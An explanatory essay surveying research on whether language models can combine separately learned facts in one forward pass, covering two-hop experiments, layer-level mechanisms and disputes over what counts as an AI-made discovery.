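# Does difficulty in combining separately learned facts limit what AI can discover?

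## The argument that AI cannot find unwritten connections

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In the process they store many of the facts that people have written down, but this doesn't guarantee that they can combine those facts into something nobody has written down. In August 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, asked Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, why models with "basically the entire corpus of human knowledge memorized" had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and would see a cure in that connection.

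Amodei agreed that there had been no "big" discoveries. He attributed this mostly to the models' general level of skill, which he expected to rise as companies trained larger models with more computing power. But the models already held far more facts than any person, and he thought that alone should have given them some advantage. When it came to explaining why it hadn't, he said, "I don't really have an answer to that." He thought biology was the most promising field, because a biologist has to know many things, whereas a physicist has to come up with a formula. He judged the models to be "just on the cusp" of combining the facts they had stored.

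### The first replies

Patel also posted the question on Twitter. Most people who replied accepted its premise, as Noah Carl observed in the magazine Aporia. The most popular reply came from Eric Michaud, a graduate student at MIT, who speculated that the algorithms behind higher cognition may not be the best way for a network to get better at predicting the next word, in which case training would not favor them. In 2023, the economist Alex Tabarrok answered, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." In February 2025, in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question*, he called this "less clear today" and relayed Patel's report that nobody had offered a good answer.

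Cole Wyeth, an AI researcher, made a stronger claim on the forum LessWrong that month. He wrote that language models had never done anything important and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in any science. Abram Demski, another researcher, asked the forum for counterexamples and gave a second-hand one. In Demski's account, a chemist could not get one step of a synthesis to work, and a model gave him a plausible explanation and a modified set-up that fixed the problem. The chemist assumed that the model had got the idea from the internet, but he could not find it there even once he knew what to look for. Demski drew only a weak conclusion from this, which seems right because it was a rumour he was asking others to confirm.

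He also pointed to an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris without writing out any reasoning, although no single distance is enough to identify it. Demski noted that the set-up is artificial and that people already knew the answer.

AI systems have since made major discoveries, including a 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. The counterexample appears in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Wyeth had said in Demski's thread that a proof of any open conjecture would count against him, provided nobody had constructed the conjecture for the purpose, so his claim as he worded it no longer holds. Patel was still asking his question in April 2025, in an interview with the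 forecasters Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo. One explanation METR offers for the change since then is that developers now train models not only on human writing but also on tasks where the world, or a program, shows whether an attempt succeeded. If so, Michaud's explanation may have been right about training on human writing alone.

None of this establishes why the early models found so little, or whether the same cause still limits newer ones. Research on how models retrieve facts suggests a cause, but understanding it requires a few basic concepts.

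### How a model stores and combines facts

A language model stores facts in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. The model holds the fact that John Lennon performed "Imagine" only in the sense that its weights turn a text asking for the song's performer into the prediction "John Lennon". It contains no list of facts that a person could read. Researchers call knowledge stored this way parametric knowledge, as opposed to what the model reads in the prompt.

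To answer a prompt, the software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them through the network's layers in order. One run through the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. The software adds that token to the text and runs the network again.

Take the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?", which comes from *Hopping Too Late* (2024), a study of how models handle questions of this kind. It needs two facts, each of which has the form (source, relation, target):

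(Imagine, performer, John Lennon)
(John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono)

Each lookup is called a hop. This is a two-hop question because the target of the first fact is the source of the second. In general, the two facts are (e₁, r₁, e₂) and (e₂, r₂, e₃), and the question includes e₁, r₁ and r₂ but not e₂. The omitted entity e₂, here John Lennon, is called the bridge entity.

A model can get from "Imagine" to "Yoko Ono" by first writing that John Lennon performed the song, which leaves only a one-hop question about his wife. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought, or written reasoning. A model that must answer immediately produces the first word of its answer in a single forward pass, so it has to identify Lennon and then use that to identify Ono without writing anything in between. This ability is called latent composition, and early language models seemed to lack it, at least for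 many pairs of facts.

The Lennon question is a poor test of it. Lennon, Ono and "Imagine" co-occur in countless articles, so a model could learn to associate the song with Ono directly, without passing through Lennon. Researchers call this a shortcut, and it can be hard to rule out. Suppose a model is asked for the national anthem of the country where the University of Washington is located. The word "Washington" probably appears near "The Star-Spangled Banner" in many documents, and it also makes the country easy to guess. To screen out such cases, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) used two other models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, to guess the bridge entity (here, the country) from the name alone, and dropped every case in which either guessed correctly. The remaining cases included the International Graduate School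 of English, which is in South Korea, and the actress Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel.

### The four premises

The case for a lasting limit on discovery has four premises, and a different body of evidence bears on each.

1. Models combine only facts that occur together in text. Training experiments test this most directly: researchers teach a model two facts in separate documents and then ask a question that needs both. Tests of leading models on questions screened for shortcuts bear on it as well, and so do measurements inside the network. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), for instance, uses prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". If a model really goes by way of Stevie Wonder, then the more strongly it recalls him internally, the closer its answer should come to the one it gives when the prompt names him. The experiment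 with the unnamed city counts against the premise in its strict form.

2. Connections that nobody has written down need facts that do not occur together. This sounds true by definition but is not quite, since two facts can sit in the same article for years before anyone draws the conclusion. The relevant evidence is historical, and consists of cases in which someone joined findings from separate literatures, such as Don Swanson's link between fish oil and a circulatory disorder in the 1980s.

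3. Written reasoning and tools do not make up the difference. To test this, researchers can give the same model the same questions with and without a chain of thought, a search engine, or new training text that puts the facts side by side.

4. Discovery depends largely on such connections. Here the evidence is the record of what AI systems and people have discovered, and how. Amodei's contrast between biology and physics is already a reason for doubt, because it implies that some fields advance by joining many known facts and others by long reasoning from a few.

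Suppose that models can combine only facts that appeared together in training, that unwritten connections require combining facts that did not, and that neither written reasoning nor tools help. Then models cannot find unwritten connections. Concluding that they cannot make discoveries also requires the claim that discovery depends on such connections. A mathematical proof by a model could therefore refute the conclusion about discovery without refuting the one about connections. Of the four claims, the one about written reasoning and tools seems the most open to challenge. It covers everything a model can do besides answering immediately, but the finding that prompted the argument concerns only models that answer immediately.

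If the argument were sound, AI's inability to join scattered facts would hinder research, but it would also hinder anyone using AI to plan harm. Later in the same interview, Amodei told Patel that some of the information needed for a biological attack is scattered across textbooks or appears in none. In Anthropic's tests, the models mostly failed to supply this information, though they sometimes succeeded.

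### Answering, checking and noticing

A good deal of the disagreement comes from running together tasks that make quite different demands on a model.

Answering means responding to a question that requires a connection, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" The person asking already indicates that a connection exists and where it starts. Checking means judging a connection that somebody else proposes. For example, a doctor who suspects that a blood-pressure drug might relieve a skin disease could ask a model whether the known biology of the two supports the idea. The prompt would then contain both ends of the connection. Noticing means finding a connection that nobody asked about. In Patel's example, a system that has read about two causes of one symptom reports, unprompted, that they point to a cure.

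Almost all the experiments on two-hop questions measure whether a model can answer when asked, but Patel was asking about noticing connections unprompted. A model might fail to combine two facts in one forward pass and still be good at checking a proposed connection, because it is given both of the things to connect. A model could also answer every two-hop question correctly and never notice a connection unless someone asked about it. In his quip, Tabarrok was in effect guessing that models could already answer such questions and that people just hadn't asked them.

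*LLM Daydreaming*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, gave the fullest early account of why noticing might be the harder problem. People keep thinking in the background when their minds are unoccupied, and occasionally a link between two remote ideas occurs to them. Focused work seems to suppress such thoughts, and a break brings them back. A language model runs only when prompted, and then works on that prompt. It also learns nothing from its own thoughts, because its weights stay fixed after training. Gwern knew of no person with comparable amnesia who had produced major new ideas. The essay proposes a loop as a remedy. A program draws two concepts at random from a store, a model looks for a non-obvious link between them, and a second model grades the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Results that pass go back into the store for further pairing.

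The search would be expensive because a store of n facts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them useless. Gwern's rough guess, based on how people think, was that each unit of useful work might take up to twenty units of background search, and that few customers would pay for it. Narrowing the search to topics near the user's interests would save money, but it might miss the most valuable links, which may be the most remote. The scheme is feasible only because grading an idea is easier than having one. On this account, discovery is limited by search and selection, and even a model with perfect latent composition would face that limit.

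### What counts as a discovery by an AI

People often disagree about what belongs in the record of discoveries, and without agreement the record cannot be used to test the argument. *We'll Be Arguing for Years*, a commentary published by the policy research organisation RAND in June 2025, explains why. It followed a remark by Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, that scientists were getting "legitimately good and useful novel ideas" from the company's newest models.

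Part of the difficulty is that AI had already made large contributions. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize. The RAND commentator classed this and most similar successes as computational, meaning that the problem was very hard but well understood, and often came with plenty of numerical data. The commentator had found no example of a language model producing a conceptual discovery, which is an idea that people can grasp once someone explains it in words, and can then build on, like natural selection or the ring structure of benzene. Carl ran into a related problem when he answered Patel with a study in which AI had generated 35 of the 40 best ideas for new products. He later decided that he had missed the point, since Patel plainly meant science.

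Novelty and usefulness are also hard to define. According to the RAND piece, getting a correct new result is not very hard, since linking several well-known facts in a simple logical chain can produce one. Finding a result that is interesting and important is hard, and what a field considers important depends partly on taste and fashion. This counts against the argument from latent composition. If chaining facts is the easy part of research, then a model's weakness at chaining them inside the network cannot be the main obstacle to discovery.

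People disagree about how much credit models deserve for discoveries they contribute to. Demski's thread on LessWrong discussed a mathematics paper for which language models had suggested an interesting conjecture and found a more elegant proof than the human authors had. The models had also produced many wrong proofs, and people had picked out the good one. One commenter called the result a joint creation; a sceptic replied that people had proved it first. Credit for a 2026 physics result is similarly divided. Anthropic (2026) recounted that physicists calculated by hand, for small numbers of particles, a quantity describing how gluons scatter. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified their expressions, found a pattern and conjectured a formula for any number of particles, and another version of the model proved it after about 12 hours of reasoning. The model noticed the pattern, but people had chosen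 and prepared the cases in which it appeared.

Many recent discoveries seem to involve less human help than that. Anthropic has reported that engineers with no formal security training asked a model to find serious software flaws overnight and had a working exploit by morning. METR, which quotes the report, cautions that even when a prompt is simple, expertise may have gone into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer. The prompt for one mathematical problem, described in Scientific American, consisted largely of instructions to make an effort, including to split the work among as many as 64 agents and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. People contributed little mathematics in that case, but they chose the problem.

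The RAND commentator doubted that an indisputable breakthrough would come any time soon, and guessed that it was most likely to come in pure mathematics, because a computer can check a proof. The commentator was right about the field but wrong about the timing. Less than a year later, an internal OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed about 80 years earlier. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* called it the first truly impactful intellectual contribution for which AI must get explicit credit, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that no earlier AI-generated proof had "come close" to its standard.

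Outside mathematics, people still dispute individual cases, and METR tries to avoid that dispute by counting discoveries. It counts any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, a much looser standard than RAND's, and looks for a change of pace around January 2026. By August, reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply and mathematical results somewhat, while seven measures of progress in algorithms showed no clear acceleration. We can learn little from such counts about most of physics, chemistry or biology, where scientists judge one another's work qualitatively. Progress can usually be measured by a single number only where answers are easy to check, so the fields that are easiest to count are also ones where a model can succeed despite making many wrong guesses.

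## Training experiments on facts learned in separate documents

Researchers outside the company that built a commercial model cannot search all its training text, so they can rarely tell whether two real facts appeared together in it. They get around this by training a model on text they wrote about invented people and places, so they know exactly which facts shared a document.

Some of these experiments fine-tune an existing model, which means they train it further on a small set of new text. Others train a small model from scratch on only the invented facts.

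### Invented couples and their birthplaces

The failure is often called the "two-hop curse", after the original title of a paper by Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), now called *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They invented 693 triplets, each with a person, their spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one triplet, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", and Hay is the bridge entity.

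A model might fail such a question only because it has never practised the format, so the researchers gave it practice. The training data contained both of the single facts in every triplet. For 450 "demonstrated" triplets, it also contained the two-hop question, answered once with written reasoning and once with the city alone. The researchers put every question and answer into 30 different wordings, which made 68,580 training examples, because a model that sees a fact in only one wording may memorize the sentence rather than the fact. They then tested the model on two-hop questions about the other 243 triplets, the "undemonstrated" ones.

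They fine-tuned four models: Meta's Llama 3 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. ("8B" means 8 billion parameters, or weights.) All four learned the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could first write out that Russ is married to Hay, although GPT-4o did somewhat worse than GPT-4o-mini. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also measure the probability the model gave to the correct city. Throughout training, it was about the same as the probability given to a city taken at random from another question.

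Accuracy stayed at chance with each of four changes to the training. The researchers removed the examples with written reasoning, removed all the two-hop examples, forced the model to store the marriages in earlier layers than the birthplaces, and rewarded it for representing the bridge entity internally.

The results so far are what the first premise predicts. The next experiment adds only weak support. When the researchers put both facts about a couple in the same document, marriage first, Llama 3 8B could answer some of the two-hop questions without written reasoning. But it may not have combined the facts, because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, such a document trains the model to predict Showing directly from Russ.

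They also tried separating the two facts with other material. A few remarks about the couple's height and hobbies made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy but left it above chance. This is weak evidence that the model combined the two facts, because a model that had learned only which names share a document could pick one of the four cities and be right a quarter of the time. Facts about ten other couples brought accuracy down to chance, though the correct city still got slightly more probability than a random one.

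### One invented fact and one real one

The strongest evidence against the premise came from mixing invented facts with real ones. The researchers made 17 small datasets, each with about 20 facts that tied a fictional person to something real, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these facts alone, without any two-hop examples, and relied on the real facts it had already learned, such as that Martin Odersky created Scala. Since Nadia is fictional, no document could have linked her to Odersky.

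Without written reasoning, the model correctly answered about 20% of questions such as who created Nadia's favourite language, across 63 types of question, which is well above chance. It knew more than 99% of the new facts but only about 65% of the real ones, so it seems to have combined the two in a little under a third of the cases where it knew both. The strict form of the premise is therefore false, because a model can combine two facts that never shared a document, although it does so unreliably. Balesni and colleagues did not know why a real fact should make such a difference.

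*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) found a similar rate with a different method. Shi taught three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, new facts that contradicted what they had learned before. One such fact was that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan, and the models were then asked who is the head of state of that person's country. The models could repeat the new facts 97 to 100% of the time, but they correctly answered only about 30% of 213 such questions. With the original facts in place of the new ones, they correctly answered 51 to 54%.

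Shi then changed the training objective so that the phrase "the country of citizenship of" this person would produce nearly the same internal state as the word "Japan". Accuracy rose to between 62 and 71%, again with no two-hop examples in training. So at least part of the failure comes from the way fine-tuning stores a fact, and experiments that rely on fine-tuning may underestimate how well models can combine facts.

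### People who never appear in a combined sentence

Training from scratch removes that worry. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birthday, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work. The researchers divided the people into two halves of 50,000 and gave each person one friend and one enemy from their own half. They then trained a model on all the biographies and, for one half only, on extra text that combined two facts.

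Without the extra text, the model correctly answered 97% of questions about single facts and about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born. The researchers tried nine kinds of extra text, some written as ordinary sentences and some as database-like records. Some kinds named the bridge entity and others left it out. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of the people in the exposed half. They tested it on the remaining quarter and on the other half, who had appeared only in separate biographies.

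| Extra text about the exposed half | Example | Two-hop accuracy, exposed half | Two-hop accuracy, other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sentences that name the friend | "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford." | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Sentences that omit the friend | "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Records that omit the friend | Marcus Halloway; friend's birth city; Ashford | 0.71 | 0.01 |
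| Sentences and records, each with and without the friend | | 0.76 | 0.01 |

The high scores in the third column are less impressive than they look, because a sentence that omits the friend's name states the answer to the two-hop question outright. A model trained on a sentence saying where Marcus Halloway's friend was born can answer without having learned who the friend is. In the best condition, accuracy was lower (60%) on the questions for which the model had learned both single facts than it was overall, which suggests that many of its correct answers did not come from those facts. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1 or 2% in every condition, even for the exposed half. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the extra text probably creates associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

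The sentences that name the friend are more informative. "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford" states both facts in one sentence, yet the model still scored 2%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that facts combine because they appeared together. Llama 3 8B's partial success with shared documents may be due to its size (it has about 65 times as many parameters as the smallest model here) or to the shortcut.

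No format helped with the half that never appeared in combined text. The researchers infer that latent composition requires exposure to combined contexts in pretraining. That is too strong as a general claim, because Llama 3 8B could sometimes name the creator of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite language, even though she never appeared in a combined context either. The experiments also used only synthetic text, models of at most 774 million parameters, and two types of relation between people (friend and enemy). The researchers argue that a larger model would not help, since size cannot supply a missing training signal. They leave open whether long natural documents, in which related facts often appear together, could supply it.

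### The second fact needs practice

An experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, suggests why a model would manage with Nadia and fail with 50,000 invented people. They trained a small model from scratch on facts made of arbitrary symbols. The model saw every fact on its own, but only some, the "practised" facts, also appeared inside two-hop questions during training. The researchers then tested all four ways of pairing practised and unpractised facts.

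The model eventually answered new questions perfectly when both facts were practised. Later in training, it also began to answer questions in which only the second fact was practised. When the second fact was unpractised, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued. An unpractised fact can therefore serve as the first hop, but a fact can serve as the second hop only if it has been used that way before.

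This explanation fits the results above fairly well. Nadia's taste in programming languages is a new first hop. The second hop, from Scala to its creator, is old knowledge, and the web probably contains many sentences that identify Odersky through a description of the language. In the experiment with the couples, by contrast, nothing in training used Hay's birthplace as a second hop, and the same is true of every fact about the unexposed half of the 100,000 people. This explanation is still a guess for Llama, because nobody has checked how its training text used the Scala fact.

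Other work with small models supports the asymmetry and describes it more precisely. In *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a model on data where some facts appeared alone or as the first hop, but never as the second. The model failed only on questions that needed those facts as the second hop, even though they had appeared often in other roles.

Nor does it seem to be enough to place a fact where a second hop would go. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes training models similar to GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on single facts laid out in that position. This did not by itself let the models combine them. (Transformers are the type of network behind nearly all current language models.)

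Zhang and colleagues largely removed the asymmetry in their small model, once by giving the upper layers extra training and once by running the input through the same layers twice. But whether such a remedy works may depend on how the model is trained. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) built a network that runs its input through its layers twice and passes the bridge entity from the first run to the second. When trained to predict only the answers, it could answer almost all the questions whose bridge entity had appeared in no two-hop training example, while a standard transformer answered almost none. When it was instead trained to predict every token, as companies train language models, its accuracy rose and then declined, even though it could still recall both facts.

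### How much practice it takes

If models need practice to combine facts, the amount of practice matters. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, using the smallest version of GPT-2, trained from scratch. In their larger dataset, 500 invented people are related to one another in 20 ways, such as teacher, instructor or advisor. The model reads a profile of each person, which lists only that person's own relations, and practises on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The researchers then test it on questions they held back from training.

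This dataset has 40,000 possible two-hop questions, and training on half of them raised the model's accuracy on the rest to almost 100%. The two facts needed to answer a held-back question are in different people's profiles, and no training question paired them. But the model had practised using each fact separately, in about ten training questions on average.

With the same number of practice questions, accuracy on three and four hops was no better than guessing. To get above 80% in the larger dataset, the model needed 10 times as many practice questions for three hops (about 200,000) and 100 times as many for four (about 2 million). In a smaller dataset with half as many people and relations, it needed 5 times as many for three hops and 20 times as many for four.

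The main reason seems to be the number of possible sequences of relations. With 20 relations, there are 20ᵏ sequences of k hops, so 400 for two hops and 160,000 for four. With only one relation allowed at each of the first two steps, the original 20,000 practice questions were enough for four hops. The order of practice also mattered. A model that started with two-hop questions and then moved on to three and four needed 5 times the original number of questions for four hops, while a model trained on all three kinds mixed together needed 100 times as many.

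Yao and colleagues also proved that longer chains eventually need deeper networks. Suppose that a transformer's pattern of attention (which words it draws information from) does not depend on the person in the question. Then for some sets of relations the number of layers L must satisfy

L ≥ k / (8pdH),

where p is the number of bits the network uses for each number, d its width and H the number of attention heads in each layer. In practice this rules out very little. For the smallest GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is more than a million, so the bound would not demand a second layer until the chain had more than a million hops. The data requirement is the more serious obstacle. The researchers saw it persist in models of up to 770 million parameters and did not test larger ones.

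### When both facts are in the prompt

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) comes closest to directly testing whether ordinary web text gives a model enough practice at combining facts. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens of filtered web text. These models are far larger than those trained from scratch in the other experiments.

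In the test, a prompt gives the birth years of three people, such as 1987 for Ann. It then introduces three more people and matches each of them by birth year to someone in the first group, so Bob might share Ann's birth year. The model has to complete the sentence "Bob was born in the year of". Nearly every model scored within five percentage points of the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years. The only exceptions were the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which reached about 50%, but they lost most of that advantage when Allen-Zhu scattered 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text among the statements. All the models answered almost perfectly when the prompt directly stated the year they had to give and contained no unrelated text.

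This test gives the model both facts in its context, so the model does not have to retrieve anything from its weights. The result therefore cannot show whether models can combine facts learned from separate training documents. It does show that having both facts in context is not enough for a model to chain them in one forward pass, and that this skill appears late in ordinary training. Allen-Zhu thinks larger models may well learn it, and advises developers to add simple two-hop examples to the training text early on.

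Allen-Zhu's result is probably compatible with a seemingly opposite one from Balesni and colleagues. They gave Llama 3 8B the facts about eleven couples in a prompt, in random order and without any fine-tuning, and it answered some two-hop questions about them. Allen-Zhu's models had only been trained to predict text, whereas this Llama had also been trained to follow instructions, and Meta trained the closely related Llama 3.1 on about fifteen times as many tokens. Llama's success may also be modest. Balesni and colleagues describe its accuracy as "non-zero", and picking at random among the eleven cities in the prompt would give the right answer 9% of the time.

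### The hidden city

The experiment with the unnamed city, which Demski cited as a possible counterexample, predates nearly all of this work. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave five well-known cities meaningless labels such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city. Each statement gave the distance or direction from the unnamed city to a known one at least 2,000 kilometres away. The researchers added noise to the distances so that the model could not look them up in its memory. The model then named the city correctly 56% of the time without written reasoning.

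The researchers found similar abilities in four other tasks. A model trained only on the results of coin flips tended to favor the correct value for the coin's bias, even though telling a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. A model trained only on the inputs and outputs of a simple function could often write down the function. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks where the researchers compared the two. They still called the ability unreliable, and thought models of the time were unlikely to show it in the more complex cases that matter for safety.

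At the time, this looked like strong evidence that models can piece together scattered information, and in one sense it was. But training rewarded the inference in this case, because thousands of statements about City 50337 depend on one hidden fact, and a model that works out that the city is Paris gets better at predicting the next distance. Training gives no comparable reward for connecting the facts about Russ and Hay, because a model can learn the marriage and the birthplace perfectly without doing so.

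The same paper also includes a test closer to combining two new facts. The researchers trained a model on 19 functions and asked it to apply one to the result of another. It beat the baseline by only 6%, even though it had been trained on such combinations of eight other functions. It did better when asked about the typical food of a hidden city, giving the right dish a probability of 57% against dishes from neighbouring countries. This required combining a newly learned fact, that the city is Paris, with one learned in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues later found a similar contrast between combining two invented facts and combining an invented fact with one from pretraining.

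Later work has extended the finding about hidden facts, but not to combining pairs of facts. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups it with a 2025 result by Betley and colleagues that models can describe a behaviour they were trained only to display. In both cases, many examples point to a single conclusion. The hidden-city result therefore refutes the idea that models can use only what some document states, but it gives little reason to expect them to combine two isolated facts.

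### What is left of the first premise

The experiments contradict the first premise if it means that the exact pair of facts must have appeared together in text. Llama 3 8B linked Nadia to Odersky, and the small GPT-2 models answered thousands of questions about pairs of facts that never appeared together in their training text. Appearing together doesn't guarantee success either, as the 2% result for Marcus Halloway and Delia Crane shows.

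The results are consistent with a weaker claim, that a model can combine a fact with others if training has used the fact in varied ways. Varying only the wording was not enough. Thirty paraphrases of each fact did not help models combine the facts about Russ and Hay, and five reshuffled versions of each biography did not help with the 50,000 people in the unexposed half. Small models did better when other questions had already used the fact as a second step.

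This probably affects the knowledge of a model trained on the web unevenly. Writers refer to France or Scala in many indirect ways, so the model gets plenty of practice using facts about them, but it gets almost none with a measurement that appears in a single obscure article. It would then probably connect a new finding with textbook knowledge fairly often, and connect two obscure findings hardly ever. This prediction extrapolates from small models, and none of these experiments varied how often a real fact appeared in pretraining. It also applies only to answers given in a single forward pass. The four models that were at chance on Russ and Hay had learned both facts, and usually got the city right once they could write down the spouse's name.

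## Why separately learned facts fail to combine inside a model

If a model has learned both facts about Russ and Hay but cannot combine them in one forward pass, it must be failing to use one fact after the other. Researchers have proposed three causes. The layers that need the second fact may not contain it. The network may represent the bridge entity in a form it cannot use for a new lookup. Or the upper layers may have learned only to turn a finished answer into a word. These explanations overlap, and most of the evidence for them comes from small models.

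### A two-hop lookup, layer by layer

Every token in a prompt has a hidden state, a list of numbers that each layer updates. Each layer first uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens, then uses a small network called an MLP to add information stored in its weights, including facts. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a prediction of the next token.

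*Hopping Too Late* traced prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" through six models with 32 to 80 layers. To read a hidden state, the researchers copied it into an unrelated prompt in place of a dummy word and let the model continue the text. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, they counted the state as containing him. On questions that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge entity (here, Lennon) first appeared at the word "Imagine" around layer 8 of 40. The middle layers carried information from there to the last word of the prompt, where the answer appeared around layer 17.

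When a model knew both facts but failed the combined question, the bridge entity often appeared later, around layer 12 instead of layer 9 in Llama 3 8B. The pattern held in four of the six models, though the difference was tiny in one of them. The researchers suspected that by the time the network had identified Lennon, the remaining layers no longer held the fact about his wife. They tested this by copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one and continuing the forward pass from there. This "back-patching" produced the right answer in 32 to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token.

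These percentages are upper limits on what the method could achieve, because the researchers counted a failure as fixed if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. Still, the result is hard to explain unless the earlier layers contained something that the later ones lacked.

### The missing second copy

Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so layer 20 cannot use a fact stored only in layer 6. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) showed how a model can get around this and what doing so requires. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities, and on two-hop questions built from 95% of those facts. The other 5% appeared in training only as single facts.

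After about 14,000 training steps, the model answered more than 99% of its training questions correctly but at most 9% of new two-hop questions, even when those used practised facts. It had mostly memorized the answers. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all the new questions about practised facts, a delayed generalisation that researchers call "grokking". On questions about the unpractised 5%, it had made no progress after 2 million steps.

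By the end of training, the lower five layers of the model found the bridge entity and the upper three found the answer, so the upper layers needed a second copy of every fact that served as a second hop. This still takes less storage than memorizing the answers. In one set-up, training included 273,600 two-hop questions, so a model that memorized would have to store that many answers on top of the 40,000 facts, while two copies of every fact come to 80,000 items. Training slightly penalises large weights, and Wang and colleagues think this gradually pushes the model towards the solution that stores less. But nothing in training favours a second copy of a fact that never serves as a second hop.

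The long delay can be avoided. With 18 two-hop questions for every practised fact, the model reached 97% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) also reports that grokking is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to form the mechanism that combines facts.

Wang and colleagues found no such failure when the question was a comparison, such as which of two people is younger. The model again needed long training, but it then answered correctly even when the ages had never appeared in a comparison. It looked up both ages at the same time in the lower layers and compared them in the upper ones, so a single copy of each fact was enough. Some connections that matter for discovery have the same structure. To determine whether two substances affect the same hormone, for example, a network could in principle look up each substance separately.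 The missing copy is a problem for chains, in which the network must finish one lookup before starting the next.

Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI lab, found evidence for the second copy without looking inside the network. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, started from an earlier finding that a fully trained transformer can store about 2 bits of information per parameter. The size a model needs to learn a dataset should therefore reveal how much it is storing. If N people each have R relations to other people, identifying one person takes log₂N bits, and there are three possibilities:

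- one copy of each fact: N × R × log₂N bits
- two copies of each fact: 2 × N × R × log₂N bits
- every two-hop answer memorized separately: N × R² × log₂N bits

For 1,000 people with 17 relations each, these come to about 170,000, 340,000 and 2.9 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model would need about 85,000, 170,000 or 1.4 million parameters, not counting those for names and other details.

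Johnston and colleagues trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on datasets describing up to 250,000 people. When the models had to answer immediately, the results best matched a model that stores two copies of the facts. When the models could write out the intermediate person, the results were close to what one copy would require. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts, and simple classifiers trained to detect the intermediate person in the hidden states failed, even in models that seemed to be combining facts.

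They also found that with only four relations per person, some small models got stuck using their limited capacity to memorize two-hop answers. These models barely learned the single facts, although they would have done better by learning to combine those facts.

### What the upper layers learn from a single fact

Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of dataset and a network of the same size to find out why the second copy is missing. In an invented example of their test, Tamsin's teacher is Orrin, and Orrin was born in Velm. The training data includes both facts, but separately. The researchers then ask the model where Tamsin's teacher was born, a question that never appears in training.

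Training varies in whether it uses the two facts in other two-hop questions. "Who is the spouse of Tamsin's teacher?" would give the model practice in using the fact that Orrin is Tamsin's teacher. If Orrin is also Bex's neighbour, "Where was Bex's neighbour born?" would give it practice in using Orrin's birthplace.

| Test split | Tamsin's teacher is Orrin | Orrin was born in Velm | Accuracy on the test question |
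|---|---|---|---|
| II | Practised | Practised | 100% |
| OI | Unpractised | Practised | Over 80%, but only late in training |
| IO | Practised | Unpractised | Almost 0% |
| OO | Unpractised | Unpractised | Almost 0% |

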